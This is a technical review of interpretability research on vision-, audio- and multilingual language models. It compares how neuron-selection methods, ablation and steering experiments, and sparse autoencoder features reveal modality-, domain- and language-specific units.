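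To test whether the shared neurons affect how a model interprets audio, Lin and colleagues shifted them by an amount computed from text alone. This raised the rate of the intended answer significantly more than shifting random neurons did for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 of 24 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. At its strongest, the shift made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without steering and 45% with the best random set of neurons. DeSTA2.5-Audio may have been harder to steer because it also receives a written transcript of any speech, and perhaps because its language model stayed frozen while those of the other two were trained on audio.

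Studies of learned features also give mixed results. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds that most features respond mainly to one modality, while *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a large overlap between features for pictures and for text.

About 19,000 of LLaVA's neurons (5.5%) are clearly multimodal, but it remains unknown how many of them respond to the same thing in pictures and in words. Testing them on pictures alone, on text alone and on mismatched picture-text pairs would show how many do.

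## Neurons tied to one modality or one kind of image

Xu and colleagues classified about a fifth of LLaVA's neurons as clearly visual or clearly textual, based on the inputs that activate them most. This classification doesn't show whether the model needs those neurons. Other researchers have tested that by silencing neurons selected for one modality, or for one kind of picture such as medical scans. Silencing 2% of a model's neurons, chosen for modality, can ruin almost everything the model does, while silencing its neurons for medical or driving images changes accuracy by only a few points. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the neurons.

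### Scoring neurons token by token

Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, studied Qwen2-VL, which accepts text, images and video, and Qwen2-Audio, which accepts text and sound. A single prompt can contain several kinds of token, so they could not label whole prompts by modality in the way that other researchers label texts by language. Their method has four steps:

1. They label every token as text, image, video, audio or special. Special tokens are markers that the model's prompt format adds, for example to show where an image starts.
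2. For each neuron and each type of token, they compute five scores: the share of tokens with a positive activation, the average activation, the highest activation, and two averages that weight tokens by attention. A weighted sum combines the scores.
3. They add up the results over many prompts, which gives each neuron one total per token type.
4. They select the highest totals, up to about 2% of the model's neurons. They tried fixed quotas for each layer, for each token type, for both and for neither.

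The scores can give different results for the same neuron. Suppose its activations are 0, 0, 6 and 0 on four visual tokens and 1 and 1 on two text tokens. It is active on 25% of the visual tokens and all of the text tokens, so the first score ties it to text. But its average activation (1.5 on visual tokens, 1 on text) and its maximum (6 and 1) tie it to the image.

The labels are approximate because attention copies information between tokens of different types. Huang and colleagues found that tokens attend mostly to others of their own type, which makes the approximation reasonable.

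A more serious problem is that none of the steps compares one type of token with another. In the list for pictures, a neuron with an average activation of 5 on both pictures and words ranks above one with 4 on pictures and 0 on words. The selection can fill up with neurons that are very active on everything. Armstrong and colleagues removed such neurons before looking for language specialists.

### Damage in every modality

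Huang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero for all token types at once and retested the models. The average score fell from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio.

These are the worst cases. The selection of neurons depends on which datasets supply the prompts, and Huang and colleagues tried all 15 combinations of four datasets for Qwen2-VL. The average score after silencing ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, with a mean of 0.40. Using all four datasets gave 0.46.

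The results for Qwen2-Audio show what kind of damage this is. MMLU is a written multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LibriSpeech tests the transcription of audiobooks, and VocalSound tests the recognition of sounds such as coughs and laughter:

| Datasets used to select neurons | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None silenced | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
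| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Silencing the neurons selected on MMLU caused the largest average loss. MMLU contains no audio, so these neurons could not have been selected for responding to sound, yet silencing them nearly halved the transcription score. The MMLU score also fell to near zero no matter which datasets were used to select the neurons. Guessing among four options would give about 0.25, so a score near zero suggests that the model stopped giving valid answers.

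*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes a similar collapse in other vision-language models after a small number of neurons were ablated. Silencing a targeted set of neurons does not always have this effect. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), silencing the neurons linked to safety changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 points in seven models, although at least the visual sets were tiny.

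In a test where the unmodified model scored about 0.90, silencing a random 2% of neurons left the score at 0.89 or 0.90. But most versions of the method also did little harm in that test. Huang and colleagues combined ten ways of weighting the method's scores with four kinds of quota, and 37 of the 40 combinations left the test score at 0.80 or higher. The lowest test score, 0.17, came from silencing the neurons with the highest average and maximum activations, with no quota. That version is also the one most likely to pick neurons that are very active on every kind of input.

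Silencing 1% of the neurons had little effect, but silencing 5% nearly destroyed the model's performance. Most of the selected neurons were in the early layers, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the modalities converge there.

Modalities still lack a damage matrix like the ones for languages. To build one, researchers would silence only the image neurons, then test the model on pictures and on plain text. Huang and colleagues silenced the text, image and special neurons separately, but they tested the model only on image captions, where the damage grew with the number of types they silenced. Their results show that the selected neurons matter, but not that any of them matter for one modality in particular.

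### Five kinds of image

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons tied to a domain, meaning a kind of image and the questions about it. They used one dataset for each of five domains, with about 20 million tokens per domain in LLaVA-NeXT. They scored each neuron using LAPE, with domains in place of languages, and kept the 1% with the lowest scores in each part of the model.

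They studied LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, and searched the vision encoders and connecting networks as well as the language models. The table shows the number of neurons they found for each domain, and the model's score before and after they silenced all of them:

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT, neurons | LLaVA-NeXT, score | InstructBLIP, neurons | InstructBLIP, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 756 | 74.9 → 73.5 | 543 | 66.1 → 68.6 |
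| Medicine | 1,161 | 34.4 → 34.5 | 1,468 | 28.1 → 30.9 |
| Driving | 1,717 | 20.6 → 24.2 | 2,180 | 20.6 → 18.0 |
| Documents | 843 | 59.2 → 57.0 | 1,647 | 24.0 → 23.8 |
| Remote sensing | 2,605 | 42.5 → 38.5 | 2,382 | 34.7 → 33.6 |

In the language models, the number of domain neurons peaks in the middle layers, drops sharply, and rises again near the output. Huo and colleagues interpret this as three stages, in which the model aligns image features with its word space, processes them in a general form, and then writes the answer. In the vision encoders, domain neurons are mostly in the early and middle layers. Document neurons lie closest to the input, perhaps because documents consist largely of lines and simple shapes.

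The largest loss was 4.0 points, and four of the ten scores rose. Some of these changes are probably noise. When Huo and colleagues silenced only the 13 driving neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's connecting network, the vectors in the last layer changed by 0.0%, yet the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. They reported no scores for silencing random neurons, so there is no baseline to compare these changes with.

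Huo and colleagues did use random neurons for comparison when measuring the last layer's vectors. Silencing all of a domain's neurons changed these vectors by 17% to 50% in LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 8% to 33% for random neurons. Because the vectors changed a lot but the answers hardly changed, they argue that the models don't fully use domain-specific information.

### Why the damage was small

A simpler explanation is that the entropy score picks neurons the models don't need, which is also Le and Li's objection to LAPE. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested several selection methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models answered questions, read text, wrote captions and matched images with text, all using the same photographs from a single collection.

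Their own method starts by finding the attention heads that a task depends on. It then selects the neurons whose push towards the correct answer weakens when those heads are disturbed. Silencing the top 1% of neurons lowered question-answering accuracy by these relative amounts:

| Selection method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Entropy | 3.2% | −2.4% (a gain) |
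| Activation probability | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Average activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| Attention heads and correct answer | 27.3% | 36.5% |

The entropy method did little better than chance in one model and worse in the other. The comparison favours the researchers' own method, which uses the correct answers, while the others use only activations. The results for reading text are less reliable because all three activation-based methods have identical figures in the two models, which suggests a copying error.

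*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in models that listen to speech. The researchers selected neurons for each emotion, silenced them, and measured recognition of that emotion and of the others. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-Omni on one set of recordings:

| Selection method | Same emotion | Other emotions |
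|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Entropy | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| MAD | −12.9 | −0.1 |
| ConAct | −13.5 | +1.4 |

Intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Activation probability selects neurons that matter for every emotion, much as Huang and colleagues' scores seem to select neurons that matter for every modality. Entropy selects neurons that hardly matter. MAD and ConAct, the study's other two scores, select neurons that matter mainly for the intended emotion, and they were also selective in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3.

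Small losses could also occur because the model switches to a different route when its usual one is unavailable. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example involving attention. Blocking the direct path from the image did not lower recognition accuracy, although patching experiments showed that the models normally rely entirely on that path. Huo and colleagues' small losses are therefore weak evidence that the models ignore domain information.

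### What a "medical" neuron might respond to

Each of Huo and colleagues' domains is a single dataset, so the domains differ in much more than subject. A neuron that is active mostly on the medical dataset could be responding to at least four things, which researchers could separate with other inputs:

| What the neuron responds to | Should be active on | Should be inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| Image texture | X-rays of luggage | colour photographs of an operation |
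| Vocabulary | a written passage about tumours, with no image | a scan with the question "What is this?" |
| Question format | multiple-choice questions about road signs | medical questions without answer options |
| Medical content | scans and medical text, in any format | luggage and road signs |

Texture is a strong candidate for what these neurons respond to, because the image features from the five datasets already form separate clusters before they reach the language model. Vocabulary is another candidate, since Huo and colleagues count activations on image and text tokens together. LLaVA-NeXT turns an image into hundreds of tokens or more, so their counts for it mostly reflect the pictures. InstructBLIP condenses each image into 32 tokens, so the wording of the question affects its counts much more.

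The driving questions also differ in format: each comes with several images, and in testing, the prompt described the model's role, which prompts in other domains did not. Huo and colleagues suspect that InstructBLIP's many driving neurons near the output of its connecting network reflect difficulty with the instructions rather than the pictures.

The best measurement of the effect of format comes from text-only models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected neurons for subject domains in six models. Two samples shared 67% of their selected neurons when both used multiple-choice questions, 61% when both required written answers, and 35% when the formats differed. Neurons selected for different domains overlapped by 15% to 24% at one typical cut-off, so subject still seems to matter, but a large part of each "domain" set depends on how the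 question is asked.

Wang, Hu and Jiang used the same pictures for every task, which removed differences in image type. Even so, the neurons that mattered most for captions were ones shared with the text-reading task, apparently because many of the photographs contained writing. When they removed the writing and repeated the analysis, the most important neurons were the ones shared with question answering. No one has run a comparable test on Huo and colleagues' medical neurons, so "medical" describes the dataset used to select them and not necessarily what they respond to.

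### One fact, two sets of neurons

Fu and colleagues selected neurons by fact instead of by domain. As the previous section described, the neurons InstructBLIP used for questions that named a person or object hardly overlapped with those it used for questions that showed one in a picture. The overlap was larger in Qwen-VL, at about 0.3. In InstructBLIP, the neurons for questions with pictures were in earlier layers than those for questions with names, while in LLaVA and Qwen-VL both sets were mostly in late layers.

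They then tried to change facts by editing one set at a time. For each selected neuron, they trained a small addition to its output weights until the model gave a new answer, using 20 neurons per set in InstructBLIP and 40 in LLaVA. Text neurons were trained on named questions and picture neurons on pictured ones. The table shows how often the model then gave exactly the new answer:

| Model | Neurons edited | Question in text only | Question with a picture |
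|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | picture | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA | text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA | picture | 63.9% | 88.5% |

Fu and colleagues recommend editing both sets of neurons, and editing them in the better order raised all four success rates above 91%. But editing only one set affected the other modality far more than expected if storage were separate, as they propose. In InstructBLIP, editing the picture neurons changed text answers as often as answers about pictures, even though the two sets shared only about 2% of their neurons.

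The edits may be too imprecise to show where a fact is stored. A neuron on the picture list can also be active during a text question, and its altered output weights will then push the model towards the new answer. The edits also affected unrelated questions. After the picture edit, the similarity between InstructBLIP's old and new answers to such questions was only about 46 on a scale where 100 means no change. Oddly, editing the text neurons and then the picture neurons gave InstructBLIP almost the same scores as editing the picture neurons alone.

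Some of the selected neurons have little to do with the fact being tested. When Fu and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for the country of origin of an Angora rabbit in a photograph, the top neuron promoted words such as "golf" and "holes". The top neuron for the same question in text promoted country names. For the fact that a bird is a warbler, the selected neuron promoted words that begin with "War". Low overlap between the image and text lists is weak evidence that the model stores a fact separately for each modality if one of the lists contains the wrong neurons.

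*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found much more sharing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a text-only mathematics model from the same family had 4,703 of their 6,312 reasoning neurons in common, or 74.5%. Most of these "neurons" are parts of attention matrices, and the overlap partly reflects the models' common ancestor. The method identifies neurons used in reasoning, which a model could share across modalities even if it stored facts separately.

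### Sound, and other families of model

Lin and colleagues also silenced their shared neurons, which respond to the same label in sound and in text, adding more until accuracy fell by more than a tenth. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition reached that point after 1,618 neurons were silenced, while the three unrelated listening tasks did not reach it until 71,812. The targeted task reached it first in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

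They also silenced equally large sets of the neurons most specific to audio. This did about as much damage as silencing the shared neurons, although many of the shared ones ranked far lower for audio specificity. A model's ability to recognise emotion in audio therefore depends on more than specialised audio neurons. Replacing "angry" in the text descriptions with synonyms such as "furious" selected largely the same neurons, so they don't merely detect one word.

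Emotion neurons may also be partly shared across spoken languages. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested four models. In three of them, one way of combining the lists of emotion neurons from several languages identified more important neurons than the best single-language list. Keeping only neurons on every language's list usually worked worst, which suggests that the sharing is incomplete.

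Several of these findings rest on one family of models. Huang and colleagues tested only Qwen models. Huo and colleagues tested two models that both use the language model Vicuna-7B, so their three-stage account may describe Vicuna rather than vision-language models in general. Fu and colleagues found the sharpest separation in InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna. Lin and colleagues tested three models, two of them built on Qwen2.5-7B, and both failures in their silencing test occurred in the third, which is built on Llama.

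Nearly all of these models also began as text models, and developers later added an encoder for images or sound. Models trained on several modalities from the start could divide the work differently, but neuron studies have barely covered them. The closest evidence comes from *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), which used text to change facts in models that generate both text and images, then asked for pictures that should show the new facts. The pictures showed the new facts only an eighth to a quarter as often as the text answers did. Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of drawing a fact clearly, so the gap doesn't show that the models store facts separately for text and pictures.

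## Sparse autoencoder features compared with neurons

One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely to separate such mixtures into features that each respond to one thing. This works well for languages, where one or two features can mark a text as French. It is harder across images and text, because standard SAEs tend to learn separate image and text features for the same concept. Work from 2026 also suggests that most neurons mix less than the neuron described above implies.

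### Features for single languages

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used existing SAEs for the residual stream at each layer and the same sentences in ten languages. Their score for feature $s$ and language $L$ is a difference between two averages:

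$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average strength on text in $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ is the mean of its averages in the other nine languages. In most languages, the top feature scored far above the next one. The top four all scored well above a randomly chosen feature, but this is a weak baseline because most SAE features are inactive on nearly all text.

The score favours features that activate strongly over features that activate for only one language. A feature that averages 40 on French, 30 on Spanish and 0 on the other languages scores 36.7 for French, while one that averages 20 on French and 0 on all other languages scores 20.

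To check whether the features respond only to particular tokens, Deng and colleagues took sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation in another language. French and Korean nouns activated Gemma 2 2B's Spanish feature more at the end of a Spanish sentence than on their own, though less than Spanish nouns did. The French and Korean features responded less to the same nouns in this context. The features therefore reflect the language of the surrounding text as well as the token itself. The test used only five sentences per language.

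The researchers then removed each language's top two features from the residual stream, one layer at a time:

$$x' = x - \hat d\,(\hat d\cdot x)$$

In this formula, $\hat d$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. If $x$ is (3, 4) and $\hat d$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). NLL rose much more in the target language than in the others, by an amount that varied widely between layers.

Other researchers silence thousands of neurons to get this kind of effect, but the comparison makes the features look better than they are. A direction in the residual stream collects the outputs of many neurons and attention heads in earlier layers, so removing it removes contributions from many units at once. The formula also removes whatever other features contribute along that direction, even on tokens where the chosen feature is inactive.

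In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the NLL on French text by much more than the sum of the two separate increases, an effect Deng and colleagues call synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. One explanation is that either feature is enough to mark a text as French, so the harm appears only when both are removed, as with the paired fact neurons that Chen and colleagues found. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, which explains why removing it harmed Spanish.

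*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applies a stricter rule, SAE-LAPE, to Llama 3.2 1B. Its SAEs read the output of each feed-forward block, which makes them easier to compare with neurons. Each has about 131,000 features, of which at most 32 can be active on a token. The rule uses text in 15 languages and assigns a feature to a language under three conditions:

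- The feature is active on more than 10% of the language's tokens.
- It is active in at least 98% of the language's examples.
- Its activation probability in every other language is less than half as high.

A feature that is active on 60% of French tokens and 25% of Italian ones could count as French, but if it were active on 35% of Italian tokens, it would count as shared. Only 540 of about two million features (0.03%) met the criterion. LAPE usually selects 1% of neurons, which would be about 1,300 of the 131,072 in the same model.

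Most of the 540 features are in the middle and late layers, as are features shared by two to eight languages. Features shared by nine or more languages are mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits Tang and colleagues' layered account.

The study also tested whether short descriptions capture the features. One language model described each feature from examples, and another used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new text. Median accuracy was about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Two English features in the last layer show a weakness of this method. One is described as responding to fragments of conversation and filler words, and the other to the structure of formal writing. But both features passed the rule, so they are active in nearly every English example. Either the descriptions miss most of that activity, or the features respond to style as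 much as to English.

Suppressing the selected features raised perplexity mainly in the intended language, and activating them could shift unprompted text towards it. The features also work as a language classifier, which counts how often each language's features are active in a text and chooses the language with the highest count. Across the 15 languages, this performed about as well as fastText, a standard language identification tool. The classifier's performance is good evidence that the features are selective, but not that the model needs them.

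Other features respond to one meaning in several languages. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian. In 2025, they used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts shared features for smallness and for opposites, while separate features set the output language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

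Learned features are not necessarily less tied to script than neurons. When Verma and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B romanized text, the features and neurons selected for a language were both largely different from those selected using text in its native script.

### A language signal without a short list of features

Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments separated an early signal to write English from a later choice among other languages. They also used SAEs to test whether a small set of features carries each signal in gemma-3-4b-pt.

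They took the average difference $r$ between the vectors of successful and failing runs. They then chose the $k$ features most closely associated with the difference and measured how much of $r$ a weighted sum of their directions could reproduce:

$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_\beta \lVert r - X_k\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The columns of $X_k$ are the features' directions, and $\beta$ holds the weights. A value of 1 means that the features reproduce $r$ exactly. With 50 features, the value was 0.80 at layer 13. It was lower at layers 15 (0.48) and 16 (0.54), where the English signal takes effect, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. Using 100 features raised the value at layer 15 only to 0.54.

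The researchers also steered the model with features that they had checked by hand, usually three to seven per layer. They removed the features of the failing run's language, added those of the successful run's language, or did both. The table compares these changes with copying the whole vector:

| | English signal | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15–16 | 24–25 |
| Share of the difference that 50 features reproduce | 0.48–0.54 | 0.91–0.95 |
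| Outputs in the new language, no change | 0–5% | 0–3% |
| Outputs in the new language, whole vector copied | 76–97% | 6–7% |
| Outputs in the new language, features changed | 0–5% | no clear effect |

The related languages were Norwegian Nynorsk paired with Swedish, and Ukrainian paired with Russian. The English switch still failed with up to 100 features or with steering four times as strong.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that whether a signal is sparse is independent of whether it steers the output. The English result supports this more directly than the results from the later layers, where copying the whole vector also hardly changed the output language, so the features could not have been expected to do better. The model may encode the choice of language at other token positions or spread it over several layers.

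The English result also depends on the SAE. Qian and Scherrer report a reconstruction fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96 for the Gemma SAEs, meaning that the length of the error was 4% to 10% of the length of the vector. The language signal may be small too, and part of it could lie in the error. A different SAE might contain a single feature for the signal.

Fidelity was much lower in the other two models, at 0.45 to 0.73 in Qwen3.5 9B and 0.26 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. Feature steering failed in Qwen, and the Llama SAEs were too inaccurate to test. Qian and Scherrer found no Llama feature specific to one language, whereas Deng and colleagues did find language features in the same model. But Qian and Scherrer looked only at the last token of a translation prompt, while Deng and colleagues averaged over ordinary text.

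SAEs were more useful for separating language from content. Qian and Scherrer divided the active features into those present in at least 90% of a language pair's examples and those specific to a sentence, then subtracted the sentence-specific features from the vector before copying it. At layer 16, this improved the translation score by 4.60 points, apparently because it removed irrelevant content while keeping the signal to write English. The same subtraction lowered the score by 3.58 points at layer 17, where content starts to matter, and by 18.48 points at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of random features was far worse.

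### Separate features for pictures and captions

Training brings CLIP's vectors for a picture and its caption close together, so one might expect an SAE to find features that both share. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested this on photographs and captions, using a modality score for each feature:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images} + \text{average strength on text}}$$

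A score near 1 means the feature responds to images, and a score near 0 means it responds to text. In CLIP and three similar models, most features from standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1.

The study's alternative, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time. It picks the feature that best matches the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then looks for the best match to what remains. MP-SAE produced many more features with middling scores. A middling score means that a feature responds to both kinds of input, but not necessarily to the same thing in both. For example, a feature that responds to baseball photographs and the word "invoice" could score 0.5.

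In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the split. For CLIP and three similar models, they trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors. They then paired features that tended to be active on matching images and captions, and measured the cosine distance between each pair's directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

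Even the most strongly correlated pairs usually pointed in somewhat different directions. The baseball pair had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. Some of the distance could be training noise, since two SAEs trained on the same data can learn slightly different directions. Correlation also doesn't establish that two features respond to the same concept, so an image feature for grass might be paired with a text feature for baseball.

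### How training produces the split

A small example shows why an SAE might prefer two baseball features to one. Suppose a vector has only two entries, one that differs between images and text and one for baseball. A baseball photograph is (1, 2) and its caption is (−1, 2), which puts the two at a cosine distance of 0.4. An SAE could represent them in two ways:

| | Features learned | Features active on the photograph | Features active on the caption |
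|---|---|---|---|
| Shared baseball feature | image (1, 0), text (−1, 0), baseball (0, 1) | image, baseball | text, baseball |
| Separate baseball features | photographed baseball (1, 2), written baseball (−1, 2) | photographed baseball | written baseball |

If each activation vector is the sum of a concept direction and a language direction, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reproduce it exactly with two shared features, one for the concept and one for the language, or with a single feature for that concept in that language. Training that rewards few active features favours the second option because it uses one active feature per input instead of two. For 1,000 concepts in two languages, however, separate features need 2,000 directions and shared ones need 1,002, so the SAE can represent every concept separately in each language only if it is large enough.

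Lee and colleagues proved a more general version of this. When concepts are rare and an SAE has at least two features per concept, training it only to reconstruct its inputs favours separate features wherever a concept's image and text directions differ. With fewer features, the SAE merges directions that are close together, whether or not they mean the same thing.

Forcing the two versions to share a feature has a cost. The best single direction lies halfway between them, and if the cosine similarity of the original directions is $\rho$, the fraction of each vector's squared length that it loses is

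$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For the baseball pair, $\rho$ is 0.58 and the loss is 21%. Matching pursuit can avoid this loss by using more than one feature. In the example, subtracting the image part from (1, 2) and the text part from (−1, 2) leaves (0, 2) in both cases, so the same baseball feature fits both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes a similar explanation for its result, but doesn't test it directly.

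Lee and colleagues instead keep two SAEs and match their features afterwards by correlation. The table shows results for CLIP when all methods have the same total number of parameters. "Caption found" is how often the correct caption ranked first for a photograph when the comparison used only the features:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Caption found | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
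| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, penalty for separate features | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The reconstruction errors are for the caption test, and the last column comes from a different set of images. Matching the features afterwards greatly improved results on the caption test without increasing the error. This suggests that the separate features contain much of the shared information, but that standard SAEs don't link the two versions.

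The same pressure could affect language features. An SAE with a feature for "small" in French can use one fewer active feature by building the French signal into it and leaving the general French feature off. Researchers call this absorption. The general French feature would then miss some French text, and the SAE would have a combined concept-and-language feature that the model itself may not use as a unit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports absorption in two standard kinds of SAE, but on artificial data with general and specific concepts, where the correct features were known in advance.

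SAE features also depend on the training data. The Gemma 2 SAEs used by Deng and colleagues were trained mainly on English text, so separate features for many French words would have done little to lower their training loss. That may be partly why a single French feature dominates. In vision-language models, an image can supply hundreds of tokens and its caption only a few dozen, so an SAE trained on an unbalanced sample would use most of its features for images.

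### Features inside vision-language models

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B between 8 and 24, using 1.2 million images with captions and balancing image and text tokens. Human raters then looked at what activated randomly chosen neurons and features, separately for images and text, and decided whether the image and text descriptions matched.

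The raters found SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than neurons. The proportion of both features and neurons that responded to matching content in images and text grew in later layers. Many more neurons than features responded only to text. Judging the two modalities separately avoids some of the problems of Xu and colleagues' survey, but the images and texts still came from matching pairs.

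The late shared features may not matter much for describing images. When Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions were about as coherent as before. By then, the model had apparently copied the information it needed into the text tokens. So a late feature that responds to both a photograph of boots and the word "boots" could have little effect on the description when it activates on the photograph's tokens.

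In steering experiments, adding the average difference between two kinds of image, such as hay bales and pizza, to the image tokens made the model describe the second kind, but vectors computed from the corresponding words worked no better than random ones. About 20 SAE features were enough to approximate an image-based vector and have much the same effect, while neurons approximated these vectors less well.

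*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reports that SAEs worked less well on images than on text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a feature for a park bench could also be active on the surrounding grass. At layer 15, a score for the similarity among inputs that activate the same feature was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text, although the two scales may not be directly comparable.

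Liao and colleagues' remedy groups neighbouring image patches that attend to one another and encourages each feature to cover a whole group. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the matching object rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Although the training change applied only to images, it also made the text side of shared features more consistent. They did not test whether a concept has different directions in the two modalities, so their results don't confirm those of Lee and colleagues.

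*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports that image and text features overlap in LLaVA 1.5, but the evidence is qualitative and the researchers call it preliminary. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to images, although its SAE had been trained only on text. An SAE can therefore learn a feature shared by text and images without paired training data, at least in a large model that uses similar directions for both.

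### The case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January 2026, challenges the assumption that neurons are too mixed to explain a model's behaviour. The study looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. The main task was to choose the right verb form after English phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, a circuit's faithfulness is

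$$\frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

To measure the circuit alone, the researchers replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average value. For the baseline, they replaced every unit in the model this way. If the preference for "have" is 4 points in the whole model, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0 at baseline, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also checked that removing the circuit eliminated the preference.

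In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits in this model and in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Earlier researchers had often compared SAEs with the feed-forward block's output, in which each number mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Circuits made of those numbers had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons. A better method for estimating each unit's contribution closed the remaining gap.

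This result shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that each has only one meaning. A circuit of 257 neurons for answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" gives some evidence on meaning. The researchers picked 23 neurons with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. One neuron in the group for "capital" was specific to English and another was multilingual, so both kinds can contribute to a single answer.

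The sign of a neuron's activation also matters. One neuron in the verb task is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. A researcher who ignored the sign would see a neuron that mixes English names with German and Ukrainian grammar. The positive and negative activations are easier to describe separately, and both relate to plurals.

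Two arguments from autumn 2026 take this further. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron with one main job can still respond weakly to other things, as the Titanic neuron does to other ships and voyages, so Cammarata's estimate depends on how much weight those weaker responses get.

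If these arguments are right, some of the mixed neurons in earlier studies may be artefacts of measurement. Xu and colleagues' neuron for doughnuts and carrots could have been adding its output vector for one and subtracting it for the other, and gate values alone would not show this. Most studies of language neurons have the same problem. Recomputing their results with the signed product would show how many neurons that seem to mix languages actually separate them by sign.

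### Selectivity, effect, error and cost

Features are modestly more selective than neurons. SAE-LAPE's strict conditions yielded hundreds of features for single languages, and Rajaram and colleagues' raters slightly preferred features to neurons. But part of this advantage comes from having more units to choose from. The SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B have 16 times as many features as the model has neurons, so the most selective features are likely to look cleaner than the most selective neurons even if the typical feature is no cleaner than the typical neuron. SAEs trained on models with random weights can also yield features that score well on automatic interpretability tests, so a high score is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

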